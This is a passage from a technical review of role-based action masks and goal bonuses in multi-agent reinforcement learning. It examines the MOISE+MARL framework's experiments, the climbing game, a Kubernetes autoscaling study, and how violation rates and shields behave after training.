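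Zhang, Yu and colleagues give a similar bound for a learner restricted to a subset of actions, but they omit the logarithm. Their proof requires γⁿ/(1 − γ) to fall below 1, where n is the number of rounds. At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds, whereas 1/(1 − γ) is 10. The omission does not affect how the bound depends on the number of actions. They also allow actions that last several steps, which shortens the effective horizon and lowers the bound further. A role in MOISE+MARL removes actions without lengthening those that remain, so it lowers the bound only by reducing the number of actions.

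Both results assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that sees the full state and can calculate a policy's value exactly. They also describe the worst case. According to Scherrer, policy iteration usually finishes in very few rounds, so removing actions may save much less in practice than the formula implies.

### From one learner to several

The bound applies directly to a team if one controller sees everything and chooses all the actions. Three agents with 6 actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions, and with 2 actions each they have 8. For 10 states and γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 51,600 rounds to 1,680, a factor of about 31, compared with 5 for a single agent. Roles should therefore help more as teams grow. But the bound does not apply directly to agents in a Dec-POMDP, which each see only part of the situation and use neural networks rather than exact values. *Bridging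 MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) trains a whole team as a single learner, and acknowledges that even this does not guarantee finding the best policy with deep networks.

Fewer joint actions can also make value estimates more accurate. Q-Mix uses the highest estimated value in its targets, and that estimate is often too high by chance. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for N agents with k actions each, the average overestimate is at most σ√(2N ln k), where σ is the typical size of an error. For three agents, cutting each agent's actions from 6 to 2 lowers this bound from 3.3σ to 2.0σ, provided that the mask also applies to the target. The proof assumes that errors for different joint actions are independent, which is doubtful when one network produces all the estimates.

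When agents learn separately, the bound on policy iteration no longer covers the whole process because of non-stationarity. If they take turns to learn, the bound applies to each turn, and having fewer actions to choose from can shorten each turn. However, the agents may still end at a Nash equilibrium far from the best joint policy.

In a team with a shared reward, every best joint policy is an equilibrium, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn nothing if both choose 0, earn K points if both choose 1, and lose P points if they differ. Once both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, however large K is.

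### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised a small game in which two agents tend to miss the best result. One chooses a row and the other a column, and both receive the number where they meet:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, each agent's partner acts almost at random. Against random play, the row agent averages −6.3 points with A, −5.7 with B and 1.7 with C. The column agent averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 for the same actions. Both therefore start with C and earn 5 points.

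The agents now take turns changing their actions to increase the reward. With the column agent on C, the row agent does best by switching to B, which raises the reward to 6. The column agent then also switches to B, which raises it to 7. They stop there because the reward would drop to −30 if either agent moved to A alone. The result is the same whichever agent goes first.

The same procedure gives quite different results when a role removes actions from both agents. In each case, each agent starts with the allowed action that does best against a partner choosing randomly among its own allowed actions.

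| Allowed actions | Rewards along the way | Final reward | Pruning loss | Learning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 6, 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| C only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Forbidding C gives the agents the best result immediately. C is a safe choice against an unpredictable partner, so it draws both agents away from A, even though it is not part of the best joint action. Without C, A averages −9.5 against random play and B averages −11.5, so both agents start with A.

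The role makes the best result easier to find but does not guarantee it. Suppose the column agent chooses A with probability p and divides the rest evenly among its other allowed actions. With all three actions available, the row agent prefers A only if p is above 61%, and random play gives 33%. Without C, the threshold falls to 47%, just below the 50% that random play gives. A slightly unlucky start could therefore still lead the restricted team to the outcome worth 7, which remains an equilibrium.

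The result also depends on which agent has the role. If only the row agent is barred from C, the column agent still starts with C, the row agent starts with B, and the team ends at 7. A designer who restricts one agent and sees no improvement might wrongly conclude that the restriction is useless.

Forbidding A would be harder to recognise as a mistake. The team starts at 6 points instead of 5, needs one change instead of two, and ends with the same 7 points as the unrestricted team. On a learning curve, this looks like faster training with no loss in the final score, although the team can no longer score 11. Lifting the ban afterwards would not help, because neither agent would move to A alone.

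### The game with real learners

Claus and Boutilier observed the path from 5 through 6 to 7 in agents that learned by trial and error. Deep learning does not remove the problem. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reports total rewards for a repeated version of the game, in which the best possible total is 275 and always playing B gives 175. MAPPO, the algorithm from the kitchen experiments, scored 175 in every run. COMA averaged 185, with a spread of 49, so it probably found the best result only occasionally.

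*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the best action "shadowed" because it earns a good return only when the partner already chooses it often enough. Actor-critic methods such as COMA train with a critic, a network that estimates how good the agents' choices are. Letting the critic see every agent's action does not by itself solve the problem, because each agent must still act without knowing what its partner will do.

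Some algorithms avoid the trap without removing any actions. Optimistic methods give more weight to an action's good outcomes than to its bad ones, because a bad outcome may be due to a partner that is still learning. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic version of MAPPO reaches the full 275. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar advantage when two agents have to meet on a grid that has a safe but inferior meeting point.

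Optimism fails when good outcomes depend on luck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant of the climbing game in which joint action (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward is still 7, but an optimistic learner, which judges actions by their best outcome, prefers (B, B) to a joint action that always gives 11.

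In *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026), agents learn as if they acted one after another, each taking into account the probabilities with which earlier agents choose their actions. In a related game with equilibria worth 5, 10 and 20, both agents start by choosing the 5-point action 60% of the time. From there, independent updates and updates in turn both end at 5, while ACPO reaches 20 from any starting point. The guarantee covers small problems in which every agent sees the full state. Even so, it shows that a better algorithm can fix learning loss without a restriction, so a designer who adds roles purely to raise the reward should compare them with such an algorithm.

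### When a limit pays

A limit has no pruning loss if at least one of the best joint policies survives it. Garrido-Merchán argues for a cautious test from game theory, in which removing an action is safe only if it is strictly dominated. This means that some alternative, possibly a random mixture of actions, earns more whatever the other agents do. For example, one action might yield 4 or 0 depending on what the partner does, another 0 or 4 in the same two cases, and a third always 1. An even mixture of the first two averages 2 in both cases, so the third can be removed.

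For a team with a shared reward, this test is stricter than necessary. C is not strictly dominated in the climbing game, yet forbidding it does not lower the best achievable reward, because (A, A) is still allowed. But a designer has to know something about the best joint policy to see this, whereas dominance can be checked without that knowledge.

The same limit can also be free in one environment and expensive in another. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. Each gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They earn 10 points if both enter the right door, lose 10 if both enter the wrong one, and pay a penalty if they split up. Consider a role that sends both to the left door every time, for an average of 0 points:

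| Penalty for splitting up | Both follow their signals | Best without the role | Pruning loss of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.36 | 5.36 | 5.36 |

The role doesn't lower the rescuers' best result when splitting up does so much harm that they should ignore their signals anyway. If splitting up does little harm, the role keeps them from using helpful information. Likewise, a fixed division of labour in a kitchen should lower the best result least where failing to coordinate does a lot of harm and local observations are of little use.

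A limit can help more when coordination is harder without it. If the unrestricted team already finds the best joint policy, a limit can't improve the final result, though it may still shorten training. The safest gains probably come from breaking ties. When two counters would work equally well, assigning one rules out nothing of value, and the agents don't have to learn to agree on one. A fixed assignment also makes separately trained agents compatible. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two training runs each reach the full score with opposite conventions, but a pair with one agent from each run scores 0.

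Training length also matters, because more training can reduce learning loss but never pruning loss. After one change of action in the climbing game, the team without A earns 7 and the unrestricted team earns 6. After two, both earn 7. If the unrestricted team kept exploring well enough to find 11, it would eventually overtake the restricted team, so a restriction that looks better in a short experiment can look worse in a long one. Longer training does not guarantee this, because an unrestricted team stuck at 7 gains nothing from it.

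### Settling down, doing well and finishing early

The team that may choose only C converges immediately and earns the least, so convergence is not evidence that a team behaves well. Claus and Boutilier prove that their learners almost certainly settle on an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time while still trying every action indefinitely, but that equilibrium may not be the best one.

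Agents can also appear to have converged when they have not. As exploration fades, each change of behaviour takes longer, so agents can stay at 5 or 6 points for a long time even though one of them could still improve the result alone. A fairer measure of speed is the number of steps a team needs to reach a given task reward, because a team that never reaches it then counts as a failure, however quickly it settles.

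The number of training steps also doesn't determine computing time, because some steps take more work than others. Scherrer compares ordinary policy iteration with a version that changes only one action per round. In the example with 10 states and 6 actions, the one-action version raises the bound from 1,200 rounds to about 23,500. But each round needs roughly n² operations instead of n³, where n is the number of states, so the worst-case work only about doubles. In multi-agent training, Matsunaga and colleagues note that updating agents one after another takes longer as the team grows.

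Roles and goals add computation because the software has to check the rules at every step. If it searches an agent's whole history each time, as mma_wrapper does for goals, an episode of 100 steps requires reading 5,050 history entries per pattern, and one of 1,000 steps requires reading 500,500. An organisation could therefore reduce the number of training steps and still increase the training time.

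## Measured effects on reward and convergence in MOISE+MARL

Soulé and colleagues compared teams with and without an organisation in four simulated environments. The organised teams earned 12% to 23% more reward in all four and converged sooner. However, the reported rewards may include the bonuses for reaching goals, in which case the teams may have improved much less at the tasks themselves.

### The experiment

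The environments differ in what the team has to do and in the roles available to it:

| Environment | The team's job | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | Predators cooperate to catch prey | Predator, prey |
| Overcooked-AI | Prepare and serve dishes | Chef, assistant, server |
| Warehouse Management | Deliver products to the points that need them | Transporter, inventory manager |
| Cyber-Defence | Detect and counter attacks on a simulated network | Several kinds of network defender |

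Each organisation also had goals. A predator, for example, might have the goal of catching the prey or of blocking its escape routes.

Soulé and colleagues used four learning algorithms: MAPPO, Q-Mix, COMA and MADDPG. MADDPG uses information about the whole team during training, but each agent acts alone afterwards. The experiment had four stages:

1. In each environment, they trained unorganised teams with all four algorithms until the reward levelled off or the team reached a limit on episodes.
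2. They kept the algorithm that earned the most reward there.
3. They started again with untrained agents, gave each agent a role, and trained the new team with the algorithm they had kept.
4. They compared the two teams.

Each combination of algorithm and environment ran on five parallel instances. Settings such as the learning rate came from a software library's recommended values or from a search in each environment.

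If anything, this way of choosing the algorithm favours the unorganised teams, because the organised team has to use whichever of the four worked best for its unorganised counterpart.

### Higher reward in all four environments

Each cell below gives the result without the organisation, then with it. Constraint hardness was 1, so the organised agents could not leave their roles. Reward deviation measures how much the reward varies over episodes. The convergence score reflects how quickly a team reaches stable performance, and the robustness score reflects how well it performs in a series of difficult scenarios. Higher is better for both scores.

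| Environment and algorithm | Reward | Reward deviation | Convergence score | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, MADDPG | 200.1 / 245.8 | 21.5 / 15.2 | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.65 / 0.83 |
| Overcooked-AI, MAPPO | 348.2 / 391.2 | 15.6 / 10.4 | 0.75 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Warehouse Management, Q-Mix | 257.4 / 307.1 | 18.9 / 13.8 | 0.74 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.86 |
| Cyber-Defence, COMA | 162.4 / 188.9 | 17.3 / 11.2 | 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.80 |

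Reward rose by 23% in Predator-Prey, 12% in the kitchen, 19% in the warehouse and 16% in cyberdefence. The deviation fell by 27% to 35%. A rise in the convergence score from 0.65 to 0.85 means that the team settled sooner, but the paper gives no formula for the score, so the rise cannot be converted into a number of training steps saved.

It also does not report how much separately trained teams differed from one another, the variation that matters most for judging whether luck explains the gains. If that variation was about as large as the variation over episodes, the gains are roughly three to five standard errors with five teams on each side, and luck alone would be an unlikely explanation.

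### Roles without goals

In three of the environments, Soulé and colleagues also tested AGR+MARL, a version of the framework based on the older AGR model. It gives agents roles but no explicit goals. These are the results with no organisation, with roles only, and with both roles and goals:

| Environment | Measure | No organisation | Roles only | Roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | Reward | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
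| | Convergence score | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| | Robustness score | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Overcooked-AI | Reward | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| | Convergence score | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| | Robustness score | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse Management | Reward | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |
| | Convergence score | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| | Robustness score | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Roles alone raised the reward by 4% in Predator-Prey, 0.2% in the kitchen and 8% in the warehouse. The rest of the gain came when goals were added, and made up 82% of the total gain in Predator-Prey, 98% in the kitchen and 57% in the warehouse. The gains from roles in Predator-Prey and the kitchen are small enough to be noise. The gain in the warehouse is borderline, at a little under two standard errors by the same rough calculation.

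Roles did not improve convergence speed and reward together. In the kitchen, roles made the team converge sooner but left its reward unchanged, as one would expect if the team without roles was already finding a policy about as good as the roles allowed. In the warehouse, roles improved the reward more but hardly changed the convergence score. A designer therefore can't assume that a role that speeds up training will also improve the reward, or the reverse.

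In all three environments, adding roles raises the robustness score by exactly 0.04, and adding goals raises it by exactly 0.14 more. This odd regularity may be a coincidence or a result of how the score works, but without a formula for the score, it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

The experiments did not include a team with goals but no roles. Such a team would show whether the goals work without the roles. If it performed as well as the fully organised team, a designer interested only in reward could leave out the action masks.

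### Whether the reward includes the bonuses

It is unclear whether the reward Soulé and colleagues report includes the bonuses and penalties added in Definition 1. They define it only as a measure of how effectively a policy achieves the environment's goals, which sounds like the task reward. But elsewhere the paper uses "expected cumulative reward" for both the ordinary reward of a Dec-POMDP and the modified reward in Definition 1.

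The published code makes it easy to record the modified reward, because its wrapper changes the reward before the learning algorithm receives it. In an example from the code repository, *MOISE+MARL*, the designer passes the organisation to the function that creates the environment. Training stops when the average reward per episode reaches 6,000, or after 20 million steps. The example defines no goals, but if it did, their bonuses would count towards the 6,000. To report the task reward alone, Soulé and colleagues would have had to record it separately or test the trained teams without the bonuses. They may well have done so, but the paper doesn't mention it.

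Even a small bonus would noticeably raise the reward. With ε at 0.1, an obligatory goal with a bonus of 1 adds 10 points each time the agents receive it. In the kitchen, the team with goals earned 42.3 points more than the team with roles only. If a dish is worth 20 points, the difference could come from two more dishes per episode, or from receiving the bonus about four times without making any more dishes.

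The comparison with AGR+MARL makes this concern more serious. A team with only roles receives no goal bonuses, and at full hardness it never incurs a role penalty. Its reported reward should therefore be the task reward, however Soulé and colleagues calculated it. Its gains were small, and large gains appeared only when goals, and with them the bonuses, were present.

The lower deviation suggests that the organisation changed the team's behaviour, because a bonus that was the same in every episode would raise the average reward without changing the deviation. More regular behaviour is not necessarily better, though, and masks alone could have produced it. The modest gains are also some evidence that bonuses did not heavily inflate the reward, since a bonus received at every step after reaching a goal would usually add far more than 42 points, unless it was tiny.

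If the figures are pure task reward, adding goals to roles improved performance by 18% in Predator-Prey, 12% in the kitchen and 10% in the warehouse. If they include bonuses, the true improvement is smaller, and performance could have fallen, as it did for the hurried kitchen team. The evidence better supports the more modest finding that well-chosen roles did not reduce task reward in these three environments. Running the trained teams again and counting dishes, deliveries and captures would be enough to settle whether, and by how much, adding goals improved performance.

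### What the comparison cannot separate

Soulé and colleagues conclude that MADDPG and MAPPO benefit substantially from the framework, especially in stability, while Q-Mix is more variable. The published results cannot support a ranking of the algorithms, because each is reported in only one environment. Any difference between MAPPO, tested in a kitchen, and Q-Mix, tested in a warehouse, could be due to the environment.

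The figures do not fit the ranking very well either. With an organisation, Q-Mix had a reward deviation of 13.8, below MADDPG's 15.2. As a share of the average reward, the deviation was 2.7% for MAPPO, 4.5% for Q-Mix, 5.9% for COMA and 6.2% for MADDPG, so Q-Mix was the second most stable of the four. A proper test would train organised teams in all 16 combinations of the four algorithms and four environments, rather than in only 4.

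The experiment also covers only good organisations. Soulé and colleagues wrote the roles for tasks they understood, made sure that the rules covered every observation, and did not try a deliberately poor specification. The results therefore show what happens in the favourable case where a designer knows roughly how the work should be done. In the climbing game, forbidding one action helped the agents find the best result, but forbidding another made that result impossible to reach.

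The current results don't separate the effect of restricting agents' actions from the effect of the designer's knowledge. A useful control would be a set of random roles that leave each agent as many actions as the real roles do. If teams with random roles also converged sooner, the smaller choice of actions would explain the speed. If only the real roles raised the reward, the designer's knowledge would explain the increase.

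Two environments have further complications. In Predator-Prey, the organisation includes a role for the prey. If that role limits how the prey can flee, the predators may catch it more often because their opponent is weaker. Soulé and colleagues themselves proposed the warehouse environment, where roles alone brought the largest gain. Roles may fit a task unusually well when the same people designed both, though this is not a reason to dismiss the result.

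### Training time

Soulé and colleagues report that training time grew almost in proportion to the number of constraints, but they describe this finding as preliminary and give no figures for it in the paper. They also acknowledge that checking constraints and changing rewards could make the framework hard to scale.

If "training time" means the time taken to run a fixed number of episodes, the increase is just the extra time spent checking more rules, and faster convergence could make up for it. If it means the time until convergence, adding constraints made training slower overall, even though teams needed fewer episodes.

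Suppose an unorganised team needs 1,000 episodes and an organised one needs 600. The organised team saves time if each of its episodes takes less than 1.67 times as long as the unorganised team's. If every constraint added 5% to the time per episode, the saving would last up to 13 constraints, and a kitchen with three roles could easily have more.

### Faster training, sometimes to a worse result

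Results for AOMEA, an earlier method from the same group, were less favourable on final reward. AOMEA trains agents in a simulation to help a designer find a suitable organisation. Soulé and colleagues measured how long teams took to reach a chosen level of reward with no specification, a partial one, and a full one in which they wrote the agents' joint policy by hand. They used Predator-Prey, cyberdefence, Pistonball (where a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left), and a game where knights and archers fight zombies.

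| Environment | Time with no specification ÷ time with a partial one | Time with a partial specification ÷ time with a full one |
|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Predator-Prey with communication | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Knights Archers Zombies | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Cyberdefence of a drone swarm | 12.0 | 3.3 |

In Pistonball, for example, partly constrained teams reached a certain reward in about a fifth of the time that unconstrained teams needed. These times are a much clearer measure of speed than the later convergence scores, because a team counts only if it reaches that reward.

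However, in Pistonball the constrained team converged quickly on a suboptimal solution. Soulé and colleagues note that unconstrained agents may eventually do better, because training can fit their policies to the task more finely than a designer's specification can. A threshold that both teams can reach doesn't capture this pruning loss, because the comparison ends before the unconstrained team overtakes the constrained one.

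AOMEA enforced roles by restricting what agents could do and observe, without the bonuses that MOISE+MARL later used for goals, so it resembles AGR+MARL more than the full framework. The two sets of results broadly agree that roles alone made training faster but did little or nothing for the final reward. The speed-ups differ in size, but the tasks, algorithms and measures also differ.

Learning sped up most in cyberdefence, but the result was also least dependable there. Soulé and colleagues tested trained agents in several variants of each environment and divided the average performance by the best. The ratio was 0.90 in Pistonball and 0.36 in cyberdefence, where agents had trouble finding general strategies. A specification that helps agents learn quickly in one version of a network may not help them much in another.

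With AOMEA, a designer can also take ideas from the trained agents and program the final system by hand. For the drone swarm, Soulé and colleagues built a simple decision tree from strategies they noticed during training, such as a drone switching off its communication when a suspected drone was nearby. The tree scored about −2,000, close to the top five scores in the public competition that supplied the environment.

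### A test on a cloud computing system

Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems*, measured results that goal bonuses cannot inflate, such as the share of requests a system handles successfully. Kubernetes is software that runs online services as sets of identical copies, called pods. An autoscaler sets the number of pods for each service. Requests pile up when there are too few pods, and services compete for the same processors when there are too many.

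The test system ran four interdependent services on one machine. Each agent could add or remove up to three pods at a time. The four roles covered bottlenecks, failed pods, competition over resources, and denial-of-service attacks (floods of hostile traffic), respectively. The bottleneck manager, for example, treated a service as blocked if more than 30 requests were waiting. Each role had a mission with a single goal.

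The agents trained against another agent that played the attacker, in a simulator built from recordings of the real system. When the recordings did not cover a situation, a neural network predicted what would happen next. Soulé and colleagues then connected the trained agents to the real system. The first three results below cover all scenarios, and the last two cover attacks only.

| Autoscaler | Successful requests | Acceptable delay | Requests left waiting | Recovery time | Services available |
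|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no organisation | 72.6% | 65.4% | 17.0% | 60.3 s | 72.4% |
| One agent, hard roles | 80.8% | 72.5% | 15.4% | 48.5 s | 77.5% |
| Several agents, no organisation | 87.7% | 81.5% | 9.3% | 43.5 s | 82.0% |
| Several agents, soft roles | 82.0% | 74.7% | 15.0% | 38.8 s | 86.0% |
| Several agents, hard roles | 90.9% | 85.7% | 5.9% | 33.0 s | 90.7% |
| AWARE, an existing autoscaler | 80.6% | 73.8% | 13.3% | 49.5 s | 83.6% |

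Hard roles increased the share of successful requests from 87.7% to 90.9%, cutting failed requests by about a quarter. Each figure is an average over ten evaluation runs. In a scenario that mixed all the problems, the success rate varied by 1.8 percentage points between runs, so the improvement is larger than the evaluation noise. However, ten evaluations of one trained team would not show how much another training run might differ.

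Using several agents improved results more than organising them did. Moving from one unorganised agent to several raised the success rate by 15.1 percentage points, and adding hard roles raised it by another 3.2. Organisation made a larger difference during attacks, raising the share of available services by 8.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the move from one agent to several.

In this study, a team with soft roles may take any action, and the designer influences its choices only through bonuses and penalties. The share of requests these teams handled was 5.7 percentage points lower than for teams with no organisation, and they left more requests waiting. Under attack, however, they did better than unorganised teams. Soulé and colleagues attribute some of the weakness of soft roles to exploratory actions that delay good responses, but they do not discuss why no organisation was better overall.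 A plausible explanation is that the agents pursued bonuses at the expense of handling requests.

In the Kubernetes study, both kinds of organised team had missions, but only the team with hard roles beat the unorganised team on every measure. This makes it less plausible that goals alone explain the gains in the four earlier environments. Goals may work well only when masks prevent agents from pursuing them in bad ways, though one study of one system is weak evidence for this.

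The comparison also gives the organised team two advantages. First, the shared reward covers successful requests, failed pods, delay, available entry points and traffic, but not the number of requests waiting. The bottleneck manager's mission rewards a shorter queue, so only the organised team trained directly on queue length, which Soulé and colleagues later measured. Second, their automatic search could adjust the role specifications as well as the training settings, whereas an unorganised team has no roles to adjust. A fairer baseline would also be rewarded for a shorter queue and receive the same amount of tuning.

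The organised team converged after 950 episodes instead of 1,800. A team counted as converged once its reward was stable and above a minimum. Training time fell proportionally more, from 4 hours to 1.5, because each episode took about 5.7 seconds instead of 8. The paper doesn't explain why episodes ran faster, although checking rules might be expected to slow them down. Hard roles also made the reward steadier, with a deviation of 5.3% in the mixed scenario, compared with 10.7% for unorganised agents and 9.0% for soft roles.

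The organised team outperformed existing autoscalers, but its advantage in recovery time is smaller than the paper's discussion implies. The discussion gives recovery times of 38.8 seconds for AWARE and 43.5 for Rlad-core, both learning systems, but these figures are for the group's own teams with soft roles and with no organisation. The results table gives 49.5 seconds for AWARE and 37.4 for Rlad-core, so the organised team recovered 4.4 seconds sooner than Rlad-core, its nearest rival.

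Soulé and colleagues list these limits on the Kubernetes results: the simulator may miss unexpected failures, writing the roles takes expert knowledge, training needs substantial computing power, and the experiments used only one worker machine. A designer with hundreds of machines would have many more services to cover and probably many more rules to check.

### Later work and replication

The abstract of Soulé's doctoral thesis, published by LCIS, reports improvements over centralised approaches in resilience, adaptability and autonomy on a drone swarm, a company's computer infrastructure and a system of small online services. The Kubernetes results show that much of such an improvement can come from using several agents, so this comparison provides little evidence of what their organisation contributes.

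In AOMEA's last step, a designer programs the final system by hand. MAMAD, the full design method in *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL*, instead transfers the trained agents to the real system. According to the abstract, the resulting systems showed "expected performance", met the design requirements and took less manual work to design. This is a weaker claim than outperforming unorganised agents, though it may be enough for an engineer.

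No one seems to have independently replicated these reward and convergence results. The AAMAS experiment, AOMEA and the Kubernetes study share the same five authors, who also wrote the specifications. Other researchers have much of what they would need for a replication. The MOISE+MARL repository has code for the kitchen, the warehouse and a drone-swarm defence task, and CybMASDE's *Introduction* describes the group's design platform, which covers the steps from building a simulation to deploying trained agents. The most informative replication would have someone else write the roles and would report the task reward separately from the bonuses.

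## Whether trained agents stay within the designed behaviour

An agent can obey the rules of its role without reaching its goals, and it can do both without behaving as the designer meant. Four kitchen servers illustrate the possibilities:

| What the server does | Obeys the rules | Reaches the goal | Behaves as meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers full plates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waits by the counter throughout the episode | Yes | No | No |
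| Delivers an empty plate that a faulty pattern lets through | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes a burning pan off the stove while the chef is away | No | No | Probably |

At full hardness, a mask guarantees that agents obey the rules as long as it stays in place. It does not guarantee that they reach their goals, and the bonuses meant to get them there can draw them away from the task. MOISE+MARL does not check whether the rules and goals together capture what the designer wanted.

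Earning a good reward is poor evidence that an agent follows its rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

### Violation rates

When Soulé and colleagues compared organised and unorganised teams, they also recorded the violation rate, the share of actions that break the role's rules:

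| Environment | No organisation | Roles at hardness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 12.3% | 0% |
| Overcooked-AI | 7.1% | 0% |
| Warehouse Management | 7.8% | 0% |
| Cyber-Defence | 12.2% | 0% |

The rates of zero confirm that the masks worked, but they are not evidence about what the agents learned. An agent cannot choose an action that the software has removed, so an untrained agent with the same mask would also have a rate of zero.

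The unorganised teams are more informative. They followed the rules about nine times in ten without being given them, so the roles required little that the agents would not do anyway. The agents may have found a similar division of labour for themselves, or the rules may have been loose. A comparison with agents that act at random would help to tell which, but Soulé and colleagues do not report one. If a role allows two of six actions, a random agent breaks it 67% of the time, and a rate of 7.1% suggests real specialisation. That rate would be much weaker evidence if the role allowed five of the six, because a random agent would then break it only 17% of the time.

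The rate for an unorganised team also depends on which agent counts as the chef. Three agents can fill three roles in six ways, and the paper does not explain the choice. If it used the best match, an arbitrary one would have given a higher rate.

A low average can still include serious breaches. At 7.1%, an agent breaks its role about seven times in 100 steps. Those breaches could be minor, such as chopping an onion out of turn, or serious, such as touching a stove that only the chef may use. A designer would learn more from a separate rate for each rule.

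### Removing the mask after training

A designer might want to remove the mask because the final system cannot run the extra software or because the rules turned out to be too strict. Soulé and colleagues do not report testing their trained agents without masks, but there are reasons to expect problems when the masks are removed.

Suppose a server has six actions, of which its role forbids four, and all six scores start at 0. Training raises the score of the better allowed action to 3 and lowers the other to −3, while the mask keeps the four forbidden scores at 0. With the mask, the server takes the better action 99.8% of the time. If the mask is then removed, the same scores lead the server to take the better action 83% of the time and a forbidden action 17% of the time. This is more than twice the rate of the unorganised kitchen team, whose agents had the chance to learn which actions were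 useless.

Training a neural network can also raise the score of a masked action, because the network uses the same parameters in different situations. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this for "descend", which works only on a staircase. Agents trained with masks gave it a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in places where it was invalid, whereas an even choice among their 43 actions would give it about 0.02. While the mask was on, it blocked the action, so the agents' behaviour did not show this.

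The same paper reports that mask-trained agents' scores fell from 45.6 points to −0.9 when predicted masks replaced the true ones. Those agents had no trained predictor to supply the masks, so this was not a simple test of removing the true masks.

When Huang and Ontañón simply removed the masks after training, agents earned less reward on every map but still collected at least 17 points on the three larger ones. Agents trained with penalties for invalid commands averaged no more than 1 point on those maps. The agents trained with masks had learned the task much better than they had learned to avoid invalid commands.

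An invalid command in that game only wastes a turn, but a role usually forbids actions that work. An agent that loses its mask might therefore break its role more often and earn more reward. A drop in reward is not a reliable sign that an agent has left its role, so researchers who test agents by removing the mask need to count violations directly.

Two studies tested single agents without a shield after training, with different results. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent controls a snake that wins by cutting off an enemy snake. The researchers ran each trained policy for 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield outperformed every agent trained with one, and had learned to avoid safety violations better. Deducting 100 points for each blocked action during training did not close the gap. The paper suggests that these deductions came too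 early to help the agent learn, since the shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation later.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested agents on six tasks, such as crossing a grid without meeting patrolling robots. Some agents lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. For others, the software applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. These are the average numbers of violations, with at most one per episode:

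| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

In this study, even agents whose shield was removed suddenly were safer than agents that had never had one. The result probably differs from the snake game because Carr and colleagues kept training their agents after removing the shield, so the agents could learn from their violations.

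Phasing out a shield is very similar to lowering the constraint hardness in MOISE+MARL during training. The formula for the role penalty would suit this purpose, since agents would begin to be penalised for breaches just as they became able to commit them. This approach would be worth testing for roles. An agent loses task reward when it runs into a robot but often loses none when it leaves its role, so the penalty would have to provide more of the incentive to stay in role.

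If the designer can keep a mask running, the agents may not need to train with it. Yang and Yoshida added their permissive shield to agents that had already learned to reach targets without one. These agents reached about as many targets as agents trained with that shield, and neither group had any collisions.

A designer can also change what an agent values after training, if the agent has learned the values of different outcomes separately. *Strategy Masking* (2025) does this in a game in which players can lie. The researchers trained an agent only to win, recorded its choices over 5,000 games, and calculated what it would have chosen in the same positions under different weights for lying. Its tendency to lie changed substantially. They did not replay the games with the new choices, which would have led to new positions. MOISE+MARL adds its bonuses and penalties to a single reward, so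 a designer could not adjust them this way after training.

### How TEMM infers an organisation

A violation rate compares behaviour with rules that someone has already written. Soulé and colleagues also wanted to know what organisation a team shows in practice, including a team that never received one. Their method is Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL, or TEMM. It analyses recorded test episodes in four steps:

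1. **Roles.** Agents have the same role if their histories all contain a common longest sequence. TEMM finds such sequences by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar histories into groups. The gap between the agents' histories and the sequences of their inferred roles determines the structural fit.
2. **Goals.** A joint observation is what all the agents perceive at one moment. TEMM maps how successful teams move from one joint observation to the next, and groups similar ones using K-means, a method that sorts points around a chosen number of centres, K. It then selects some joint observations as goals, for instance a narrow point through which the agents seem to pass together. The distance between these goals and the agents' own joint observations determines the functional fit.
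3. **Missions.** A mission is a set of goals that one or more agents achieve.
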